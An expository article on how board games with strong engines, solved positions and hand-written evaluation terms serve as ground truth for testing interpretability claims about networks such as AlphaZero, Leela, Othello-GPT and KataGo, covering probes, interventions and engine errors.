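# Using board games with strong engines to check interpretations of neural networks

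## The problem of checking an interpretation, and the games and networks used to study it

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights or parameters, are learned from data, so no programmer specified what the intermediate numbers mean. Researchers work that out afterwards and propose an interpretation, such as that one part of the network detects something and another part uses it. Some work on checking these interpretations uses board games. In chess, Go and Othello, a program can compute the exact state of the game from the moves, and engines, which play by evaluating positions and searching ahead, judge positions better than any human.

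### Why a plausible explanation needs a check

Suppose a researcher reports that a group of numbers inside a chess network "represents king safety", and shows a dozen positions in which the numbers are high and a king is exposed. These examples don't confirm the claim, even though a chess player would find it natural. Exposed kings tend to come with missing pawns, open files and active enemy queens, and the numbers might track any of these instead. The researcher also picked the examples, and there is no independent evidence for the claim.

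A well-known warning comes from image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made these maps for trained networks, then made them again after replacing the learned weights with random ones. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the weights are randomized. Maps made with plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had been randomized, although the signs of the values (evidence for or against) no longer matched. A simple edge detector, which needs no training, produced pictures much like some of the maps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath,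 Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the finding by calling explanations of a trained and an untrained model "visually indistinguishable", which is true for only some of the methods.

Comparison with an untrained network can disqualify a method, but passing this test does not show that the method's explanations are correct. Showing that requires ground truth, an answer fixed independently of the interpretation being tested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021), which disputes part of the 2018 evaluation, also notes that no data exist on what the correct maps should be.

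Newer methods have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and a language model can then describe each feature and score the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings these scores were similar whether the underlying language model was trained or random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases of this kind and is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics produced signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It argues that careful statistics alone would not fix the problem, because for many common questions several incompatible explanations fit a network's recorded computation equally well, and more data of the same sort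 would not show which is right.

Games give researchers a reference to score an interpretation against, though they do not remove the difficulty of checking it. For example, older versions of the chess engine Stockfish contain a hand-written function that scores king safety in any position. A researcher can run it on a hundred thousand positions and see how closely the network's numbers track those scores. Such references vary in reliability, from the rules of the game, which are exact, to an engine's evaluation, which can be wrong.

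### Networks that play to win

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, takes a board position as input. McGrath and colleagues describe this input as a stack of 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Further grids hold castling rights, repetitions and move counts, and the stack normally includes the seven preceding positions. The network passes the input through 20 layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Two small output parts, called heads, use the last layer's output. The policy head (or policy network) gives each legal move a probability. The value head predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

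In play, AlphaZero combines these outputs with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a search that visits promising lines of play more often. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it as a series of simulated games. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of continuations to a position not yet in the tree. There the network runs once, and its value estimate goes into the averages of all the moves that led there. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the rule for choosing which move *a* to follow at each step. It is the one with the highest value of

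Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move *a*, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) counts the visits to it, N counts the visits to all moves from that position, and C sets how widely the search explores. An unvisited move with a probability of 40% gets eight times the bonus of an unvisited move with 5%. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on its average value. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

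AlphaZero's training data come from games against itself, starting from random weights and the rules alone. Every position from these games supplies two targets: the final result z, and the share of visits π(a) that the search gave each move. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term falls as the predicted result v approaches the real one, and the second as the policy network's probabilities p(a) approach the visit shares. The policy network thus learns to guess, in a single pass, where a search of hundreds of steps would end up. Because of this, researchers can switch the search off and still have a strong player to study.

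DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, as an open reproduction. Its recent networks are transformers, the design behind language models, and they process each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token (a word or piece of a word). Each square has its own list of numbers, and attention heads move information between squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined a version with 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same version. Leela's training targets are those of AlphaZero, although *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the developers trained a newer and larger network by supervised learning on self-play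 games, without a continuous loop of playing and learning.

### Stockfish, Elo and centipawns

Stockfish instead uses a form of minimax search. It works back from the positions at the end of each line, on the assumption that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the search by dropping a line as soon as one good reply shows that a player would never enter it. In the 2017 comparison by Silver and colleagues, Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero searched 80,000.

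The larger difference for interpretability was in the evaluation. Up to version 11, Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted hand-written features, such as material, mobility, king safety and the bishop pair, so anyone could read off what each feature contributed. Version 12 added a small neural network, and in 2024 its developers removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. The current engine is stronger but much less readable. It is also less independent of Leela than it once was, because it is trained on positions scored by a Leela network, according to the release notes for Stockfish 19.

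Leela and Stockfish are close rivals. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that the new transformer design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which only differences have meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

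1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

McGrath and colleagues played two training stages of AlphaZero against each other from a set of tactical openings. The later stage won 82.3% of the games and drew 13.6%, a score of 0.891, which corresponds to a lead of 365 Elo points. Human ratings run from about 500 for weak players to about 3,000 for the strongest. Most games between top engines end in draws, which makes the rating differences between them smaller. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that corresponds to only about 60 points. Ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

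Centipawns measure the advantage in a position, unlike Elo, which rates players. Traditionally, 100 centipawns meant an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since redefined the unit in terms of results, so that an evaluation of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent at a set time limit, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Evaluations from Stockfish 8 and from a current release are therefore on different scales.

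### Networks that continue lists of moves

Other researchers train language models only on game records. Chess language models receive the moves of a game as text and predict the next one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did the same with Othello in *Emergent World Representations* and named their model Othello-GPT. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. Its input does not include the board or the rules, and its training did not reward winning.

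Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. In the labelling of Li and colleagues, Black has D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. Black moves first. Every move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means enclosing an unbroken row of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. All the enclosed discs then change colour. For example, Black can open with C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. The other possible openings are D6, E3 and F4. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

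The outflanking rule makes the game useful for this research. The list of moves shows directly which tiles are occupied, but not the colour of each disc, since a disc may flip many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. A short program can replay the moves and get every colour right, but a network that receives only the moves has to either learn its own way to work out the colours or operate without them.

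Finding the positions of the pieces in AlphaZero's early layers would be no surprise, because the pieces are its input. The open question is whether the network represents concepts such as king safety, which are not explicit in the input. Othello-GPT is not given the board, so finding the board itself in its layers would be informative.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Activations are the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers for a given input. For example, a unit might add 1 for every enemy piece next to the king, subtract 1 for every friendly pawn there, and replace any negative total with 0. With three enemy pieces and one friendly pawn next to the king, its activation is 2. Real units get their weights from training and rarely have such a simple meaning. There are also many of them, as each of AlphaZero's 20 layers produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations per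 position.

A probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact about the position from these activations. For example, the concept "has a bishop pair" equals 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. A program labels a large set of positions, and the researcher fits one weight per activation, plus an offset, so that the weighted sum is high when the label is 1. With two activations of 3 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −4, the sum is 1.5, which the logistic formula turns into an 82% probability that the label is 1. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on positions not used in the fitting. A high score means that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

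To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change activations in the middle of a run and watch the output. In the earlier Othello game, after Black opens on C5, White has three legal replies, C4, C6 and E6. Suppose a probe can read the colour of D5 from certain activations, and the researcher adjusts them until the probe's reading changes from black to white. On that altered board, C6 is no longer legal, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. If the network's predictions change in the same way, that is good evidence that it was using those activations to represent the board. If the predictions do not change, the probe may have picked up information that the network does not use, or the researcher may have missed other places where the network holds it.

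Activation patching is an intervention that needs no probe. For example, White might be able to give checkmate with a rook in one position, while in a slightly altered position Black has an extra bishop that can capture that rook. The researcher runs the network on both positions, then runs it on the original again with the activations for one square copied from the altered one. If the probability of the rook move drops sharply, the activations on that square carried information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues point out that if the two positions differ too much, many activations differ as well, and the test no longer isolates the mechanism in question.

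## Choosing what counts as the right answer

A probe needs labels, and an intervention needs a prediction of how the output should change. Both come from a reference, the source of ground truth that a study uses. In board games the most reliable reference is the rules, followed in order by completely solved positions, the results of a strong engine's search, and hand-written formulas for ideas such as king safety. Researchers can also compare a network with the search that normally runs on top of it, although this reveals more about the network than about the game.

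### Rules and solved positions

A short program that replays the moves of a game gets the board state and the legal moves right every time, provided it tracks more than where the pieces are. In chess, two boards that look the same can have different legal moves, because in one the king has moved and can no longer castle.

The rules do not show directly who is winning. That comes from working back from the end of the game. Finished games score 1, 0 or −1 for the player whose turn it would be, and every other position p has the value

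V(p) = the highest value of −V(p after m) over all legal moves m

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. If a player has two moves, leading to positions worth 1 and 0 to the opponent, the player should choose the second, which is a draw, so the current position is worth 0.

A whole game can be solved at three levels. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this result whatever the opponent plays. A strong solution gives the value and the best move in every position that can arise.

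*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) weakly solves Othello by showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, so the proof covers only those needed to establish the result. Takizawa chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose values would together prove the draw, and confirmed those values by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and showed that it is also a draw. Chess and full-board Go remain unsolved.

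A weak solution is a poor source of labels for arbitrary positions. Its strategy only has to secure the draw, so it may miss a win when the opponent blunders. A researcher who used it to label the best move could mark a network wrong for finding a better one. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) addresses this with an intermediate kind of solution, which gives exact values for every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything. So far it exists for 6×6 Othello.

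On the full board, researchers can instead solve the positions they need, if the game is far enough along. In the 2023 proof, solving a position with 36 empty squares required searching about a billion positions on average. At the speed Takizawa reports, that takes roughly half a minute on one 3 GHz processor core, although some positions took far longer.

Chess endgame tablebases give the exact result of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings. A program builds them by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force a win. Most middlegame positions have many more pieces, so tablebases are of little use for studying king safety, for example.

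Engines consult these tables during search, so their scores mix proven results with estimates. According to the release notes for Stockfish 16, the engine displays a win it has traced to a tablebase as 200 minus the number of half-moves needed to reach the tablebase. A score of 194 is therefore a proven win six half-moves from the tablebase, while a score of 1 is only an estimate. Anyone who averages these scores needs to separate the proven wins from the estimates.

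Exact answers are also available for small boards and for parts of large ones, and they have revealed mistakes by strong programs. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw, with a proof short enough for a person to check, and identifies positions that Stockfish misjudged. In Go, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) uses exact search to determine whether a group of stones can avoid capture. In one problem, Black can save the group with a rare pattern in which White captures several stones and Black then captures in return. An AlphaZero-style network valued one position from this problem at 0.99 for White, which means almost certain success.

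### How often chess engines are wrong

For positions that haven't been solved, the best available reference is usually an engine given plenty of time to search. Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study in which White has to give up material to win. At a search depth of 30 half-moves, the engine rated Black 2.84 pawns ahead and did not list the winning move among its top five. At depth 39, it rated White 3.99 pawns ahead.

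In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force checkmate, but Leela had not found the mate after examining 60 million positions. Its policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4%, and the search spent 7.4% of its effort there. When the researchers played that move, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions. The network's move probabilities direct its search, so the search is not an independent check on the network.

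Composers design puzzles like this one to be hard, so the puzzles don't show how common such errors are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured this without a better engine. They compared an engine's evaluations of positions that must have the same value under the rules. For example, the value stays the same after a player makes the only legal move, after the two sides' pieces and the turn are swapped, and, if there are no pawns or castling, after the board is rotated or mirrored. They also checked whether the engine's evaluation stayed almost unchanged after the move it recommended.

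Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The pawnless boards were 200,000 random positions with eight pieces each, and the other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Leela's evaluations range from −1 to 1. The table shows the share of positions in which two evaluations that should agree differed by more than a given amount.

| Check on Leela | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
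|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a pawnless board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were severe. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because White could force mate.

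Most interpretability studies examine the network with search switched off, where the failure rate is much higher. When Fluri and colleagues limited Leela to evaluating one position, 3.2% of its recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, about a hundred times the rate with 400 positions. Beyond 400 positions, failures fell slowly, by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 for eight times as much search.

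Stockfish 15.1 failed the same checks, although its rates are not directly comparable with Leela's because it more readily evaluates a position as a certain win. This version still let users choose between a neural and a hand-written evaluation. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions with the neural evaluation and 4.1 million with the hand-written one. At these settings, swapping the sides changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural version and 1.4% for the hand-written version. When the hand-written version searched only 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 4.5%. Its greater consistency therefore seems to have come from the extra search, so a study that uses an engine's evaluations should report the amount of search as well as the version.

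A failed check shows that at least one of two evaluations is wrong, but not which, and an engine can pass every check and still be wrong. Errors at these rates hardly matter for a probe fitted to 100,000 ordinary positions. They matter more when researchers select positions where a network and an engine disagree. Suppose the engine is wrong in 0.1% of positions and the network in 5%, never in the same ones. The engine is then wrong in about one in fifty of the positions where they disagree. Deliberate searches have a similar effect. An algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used to look for inconsistent evaluations found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

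### The defeats of KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacking program builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not, and it still evaluates the game as won many moves after the loss has become unavoidable. Human experts have learned to use the attack, which also works on other Go engines.

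In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The amount of search matters here, and they measure it in visits per move. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

KataGo's developer had already tried to defend against the attack by starting a small share of the training games from positions typical of it. The resulting networks beat the original attacker, but a new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The developer then added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and the last attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits. They also replaced the network with a transformer, which lost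 78% of its games at the same setting.

The two kinds of retraining protected KataGo against most of the attacks it had already met, but none of the three defences held against newly trained attackers. The version published in 2025 has the same conclusion. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quotes the Go champion Ke Jie as saying that people can beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and messy way. His remark, made on a livestream, fits the earlier results but is not a systematic test.

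Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. According to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone handicap in his favor and had five hours for the final game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The report puts Shin's chance of winning at 99% when that game began. The ring attacks are evidence that KataGo misjudges positions, but a loss from such a poor starting position is not.

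KataGo makes systematic errors on rings of stones, and other engines make the same errors. Agreement between two engines is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right if they learned in similar ways. The same concern applies to chess, now that Stockfish trains on positions scored by Leela.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that these networks "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". They infer this from the games, not from the networks' activations. The networks may contain the information without using it, and a probe could help check this.

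### From the game to the network

Even with a perfect engine, what is true of the game could differ from what is true of the network.

1. An engine's verdict is a claim about the game, for example that White wins from this position.
2. An interpretation is a claim about a network, for example that certain activations encode a threat to the king.
3. A fact about the game does not by itself imply anything about a network's inner workings. Two networks can play the same winning move, one because it has worked out the continuation and the other because the position resembles many in its training data.
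4. An engine can therefore check an interpretation only through a bridging prediction, which states how the activations or moves should behave if the interpretation is correct.

The truth about the game is often a sensible first guess at what a network has learned, because training rewards the network for winning. One could object to the third premise on these grounds, but the guess failed for KataGo, even though its training included many games where the danger to a ring decided the result.

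The correct label depends on whether a claim is about the position or about the network's estimate of it. Suppose a researcher claims that one of KataGo's activations is its estimate of whether a group will survive. In a ring attack, the activation indicates that the ring is safe when it is doomed. The interpretation fails if it is scored against the true outcome. But KataGo also plays as if the ring were safe, so this case supports the claim that the activation is KataGo's estimate.

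How elaborate the bridging prediction must be depends on the claim. For the claim "square e4 is encoded as occupied", the rules provide the label in every position, so an engine adds nothing. The prediction is that a probe can recover this label from the activations in positions outside its training set. If the claim is also that the network uses this information, changing those activations should make it move as if the piece had disappeared.

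The claim that a network values king safety has two parts, that some activations track king safety and that these activations affect the network's evaluation. To test the first part, a researcher can use a hand-written king-safety score to label positions. To test the second, the researcher would change the activations to indicate a more exposed king and predict that the value head's output falls. Stockfish's overall evaluation cannot replace either test. If White's king loses its pawns and both Stockfish and the network lower White's chances, the network may be responding only to the lost material. A better test compares positions with equal material in which the pawns are either near the king or far from it.

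If the claim is "the network foresees this mate", an engine can prove that the mate exists. Once a search has covered every defence and each one ends in checkmate, the engine's playing strength doesn't matter. Failing to find a mate proves much less, as Leela's result on Plaskett's puzzle shows. Even when the mate exists, the network may play the right first move because the attack looks familiar, without representing the later moves, so the bridging prediction has to be about those moves. For example, the activations should contain information about the mating move, and disturbing that information should make the network less likely to play the first move. It also helps to test a similar position in which one distant piece lets the defender escape, because a network that relies on the familiar pattern would probably still play the first move.

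### When playing strength matters

An engine's strength matters when the reference answer is an unproven judgement, such as the engine's choice between two quiet moves. It also matters when researchers want to know whether a network has learned an idea that humans have missed, since a weak engine might rate a good idea poorly. Strength doesn't matter for legal moves, which a beginner's program lists as accurately as Stockfish, or for tablebases, which are exact however weak the program that built them.

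A hand-written term needs a formula that a researcher can read and that matches the meaning of the term's name. Stockfish's history shows that these qualities are separate from playing strength. Version 12, released in 2020, added a neural evaluation with a design that Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. Maharaj and colleagues explain that the developers trained it to predict what the hand-written evaluation would return after a moderately deep search. The neural evaluation was about half as fast as the hand-written one but judged positions better.

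Stockfish's neural evaluation does not provide separate scores for king safety or mobility. The hand-written evaluation did, but the developers deleted it in 2023, before releasing version 16.1. Researchers who want these scores therefore still use old versions, usually Stockfish 8 from 2016, as McGrath and colleagues did in their study of AlphaZero.

These scores are exactly reproducible, but they are conventions. Stockfish's programmers decided what to count as a danger to the king and how much weight to give it, and another team would have chosen differently. If a network's activations closely match the formula, the network has learned something similar to it. If they don't, the network may not represent king safety at all, or it may represent it in a different and possibly better way.

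The table below matches claims about a network to references that can help check them.

| Claim | Reference | Bridging prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square e4 is encoded as occupied | The rules | A probe reads the square correctly in new positions | The input may already contain the answer |
| Some activations track king safety | A hand-written score, such as Stockfish 8's | The activations rise and fall with the score | The formula is only one definition of king safety |
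| The network values king safety | The same score, with material held equal | The value head's output falls when the activations indicate an exposed king | The change may affect other information too |
| The network foresees this mate | A forced mate proved by search or a tablebase | Disturbing information about the later moves makes the first move less likely | A familiar pattern may be enough to find the first move |
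| The value head judges simple endings correctly | A tablebase | Its output matches the proven results | Complete tables stop at seven pieces |
| The network has found a good move that humans overlook | A strong engine after a long search | The engine rates the move at least as highly as the alternatives | Engines err, and similar engines share errors |
| The policy network anticipates its own search | That search | Its probabilities match the search's visits | The search depends on the network it is checking |

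## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8's hand-written scores and many simpler labels to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The network learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied these concepts from human players. The researchers switched the search off and probed every layer of the network at many stages of its training.

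### How the probes work

In this study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. Some concepts have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the side to move is in check. Others are counts, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or continuous scores, such as Stockfish's score for mobility. The researchers took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, and chess writers had already discussed at length how that version differs from AlphaZero. They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for forks, pins, possible captures and pawn structure. One of these, "has mate threat", is true if the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

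The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they picked equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. They used human games rather than AlphaZero's own because AlphaZero's style of play changes as it trains. With a fixed set of positions, any change in a probe's score must come from the network.

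For a continuous concept, the probe's prediction ĉ is simply the weighted sum of a layer's activations plus an offset b. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset to minimize

(1/N) Σ (c − ĉ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

where c is the true value of the concept and N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which is why these are known as sparse probes. For yes-or-no concepts, the weighted sum also goes through the logistic formula. The penalty limits how much the probe can work out for itself, so a good prediction says more about the activations. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and training stage.

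They scored the probes for continuous concepts with

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value in the test positions. Suppose three positions have king-safety scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Guessing the average of 2 every time would give 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy in the same way, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 0.8.

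They compared these scores with two controls. The first was a set of probes on the raw input. A network cannot add information about a position, but it can make the information in its input easier to extract. For example, where the pieces stand determines whether a queen is open to capture, but no simple weighted sum of the input gives the answer. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the input, the network has made the concept easier to extract. The second control was a set of probes for random numbers attached to the positions, which scored zero everywhere. The 2022 journal version of the study also uses the untrained network as a baseline, since even random weights spread the input over many more numbers.

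The sparsity penalty complicates the comparison with the raw input. The difference in material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, is a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe without the penalty could compute it perfectly. The sparse probes could predict it only from the trained network, and they did better in later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty restricts the probe to a small part of the input. A low score on the input may therefore mean only that the relevant information is spread over many squares, so a fair comparison also needs the highest score the full input would allow.

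### When and where the concepts appeared

The probes predicted Stockfish's total score surprisingly well. From layer 10 onwards, r² was above 0.75 once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, so the typical error was less than half the standard deviation of the scores. Accuracy was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. For many other concepts, accuracy rose sharply at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose through the first ten layers and then stayed level. A second training run, from different random weights, gave very similar results.

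Some independent evidence supports this timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between different training stages before he saw the other results. He thought that the network's understanding of material was crude at 16,000 steps and solid by 32,000, and that it then improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the value head's output from a few of Stockfish's scores. Material began to contribute to the prediction at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to contribute at 32,000.

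The score for "has mate threat" rose throughout the network. Whether there is a mate threat depends on what the opponent could do next, so the network computes at least some consequences of moves that have not been played. This computation is gradual partly because each step combines information only from neighbouring squares, so working out a bishop's path across the board takes several layers. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this gradual computation without using labels, by compressing each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. They could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

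Stockfish's material imbalance term compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. Probe scores for this term and for threats peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. The network may use this information for further calculations and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

A drop in a linear probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a network has lost a concept. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress the 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and then rebuild the position from those 32. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate at detecting whether White had a queen. Yet the same fact could be read from the rebuilt position with rising or perfect accuracy, so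 the 32 numbers must have contained it. A small neural network used as a probe tracked this information more accurately than the linear probe did.

Some concepts never scored well. The number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's bishop peaked at a low score, and a few concepts stayed near zero in every layer and at every stage of training. Most of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn concept may need more activations than the penalty allows, and the low scores therefore do not show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

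### When the network and the reference disagree

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe was most wrong. For the probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network, they took the largest 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

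This is probably because the two engines search differently. Stockfish's search follows a series of exchanges to its end before applying the formula, so the formula can score the position as it stands, without allowing for an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the captures that follow. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's queen in return. The formula counts White as a queen down, although material is about to be level again. The probe predicts a better score for White, apparently because the activations reflect the coming recapture.

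A probe's prediction can therefore differ from the reference because the network evaluates the position differently from the formula, and not because the probe failed. This explanation needs care because it could excuse any failed probe. In its favor, the researchers report that they tried this combination of concept, layer and training stage first and did not tune the cutoff. However, they noticed the pattern after seeing the positions, and they do not say how often a queen can be captured in ordinary test positions. A stricter test would collect new positions with a capturable queen, predict the direction of the probe's error in advance, and then have Stockfish search each position. If the search moved the score towards the probe's prediction, the network would have been right and the formula wrong.

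Stockfish's neural evaluation also differs from the hand-written formula. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the neural and hand-written evaluations of Stockfish 14.1 on 100,000 positions. A weighted sum of the hand-written terms explained less than half of the variation in the neural evaluation. King safety matched especially poorly. It contributed less than a quarter as much to explaining the neural evaluation as it did to explaining the hand-written one, and probes inside the network also found little agreement with the hand-written score.

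The researchers then examined positions in which the two evaluations clearly favored opposite sides. The hand-written version often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. The neural version was more realistic and better at recognizing forks and mating attacks. The researchers conclude that the network has found its own, more effective way to judge king safety. That is plausible, since switching to the neural evaluation immediately made Stockfish 80 Elo points stronger. But the gain could have come from other parts of the evaluation, and the researchers judged the selected positions by eye.

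Poor labels can also cause a mismatch, as a study of Go shows. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 games with comments by human reviewers. They trained probes on two Go networks, one trained on human games and the other by self-play, to predict whether the comment on a position mentioned a term such as "ko" (a repeating capture) or "wall" (a line of stones). They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment has the term above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The average scores for the two networks were 0.68 and 0.70 across 30 Go terms, and 0.96 and 0.98 for patterns that a program detected directly on the board, including walls and ladders.

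Much of this gap probably comes from the reviewers, who often leave out what both players can already see and mention things that never happened in the game. The study's control words suggest that a high score can also mislead. The word "opponents" is not a Go term, but the probes predicted it with scores of 0.85 and 0.89, higher than for "ko". Tomlin and colleagues think such words tend to appear alongside particular situations on the board. If so, the probes found those situations and not a concept of opponents.

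### What a high score leaves open

The same problem could affect any of the chess probes, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Testing on new positions does not help if a concept and its usual correlates also occur together there. Changing the position is also difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from a rook, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check. Researchers can change the activations directly, but this may put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

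McGrath and colleagues say there is no value of r² above which a concept counts as represented. They trust sharp rises between layers or training stages more than any single score. Low scores are also ambiguous, because the network may detect the same threats as Stockfish's formula but weigh them differently. The probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. AlphaZero may have others, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for them.

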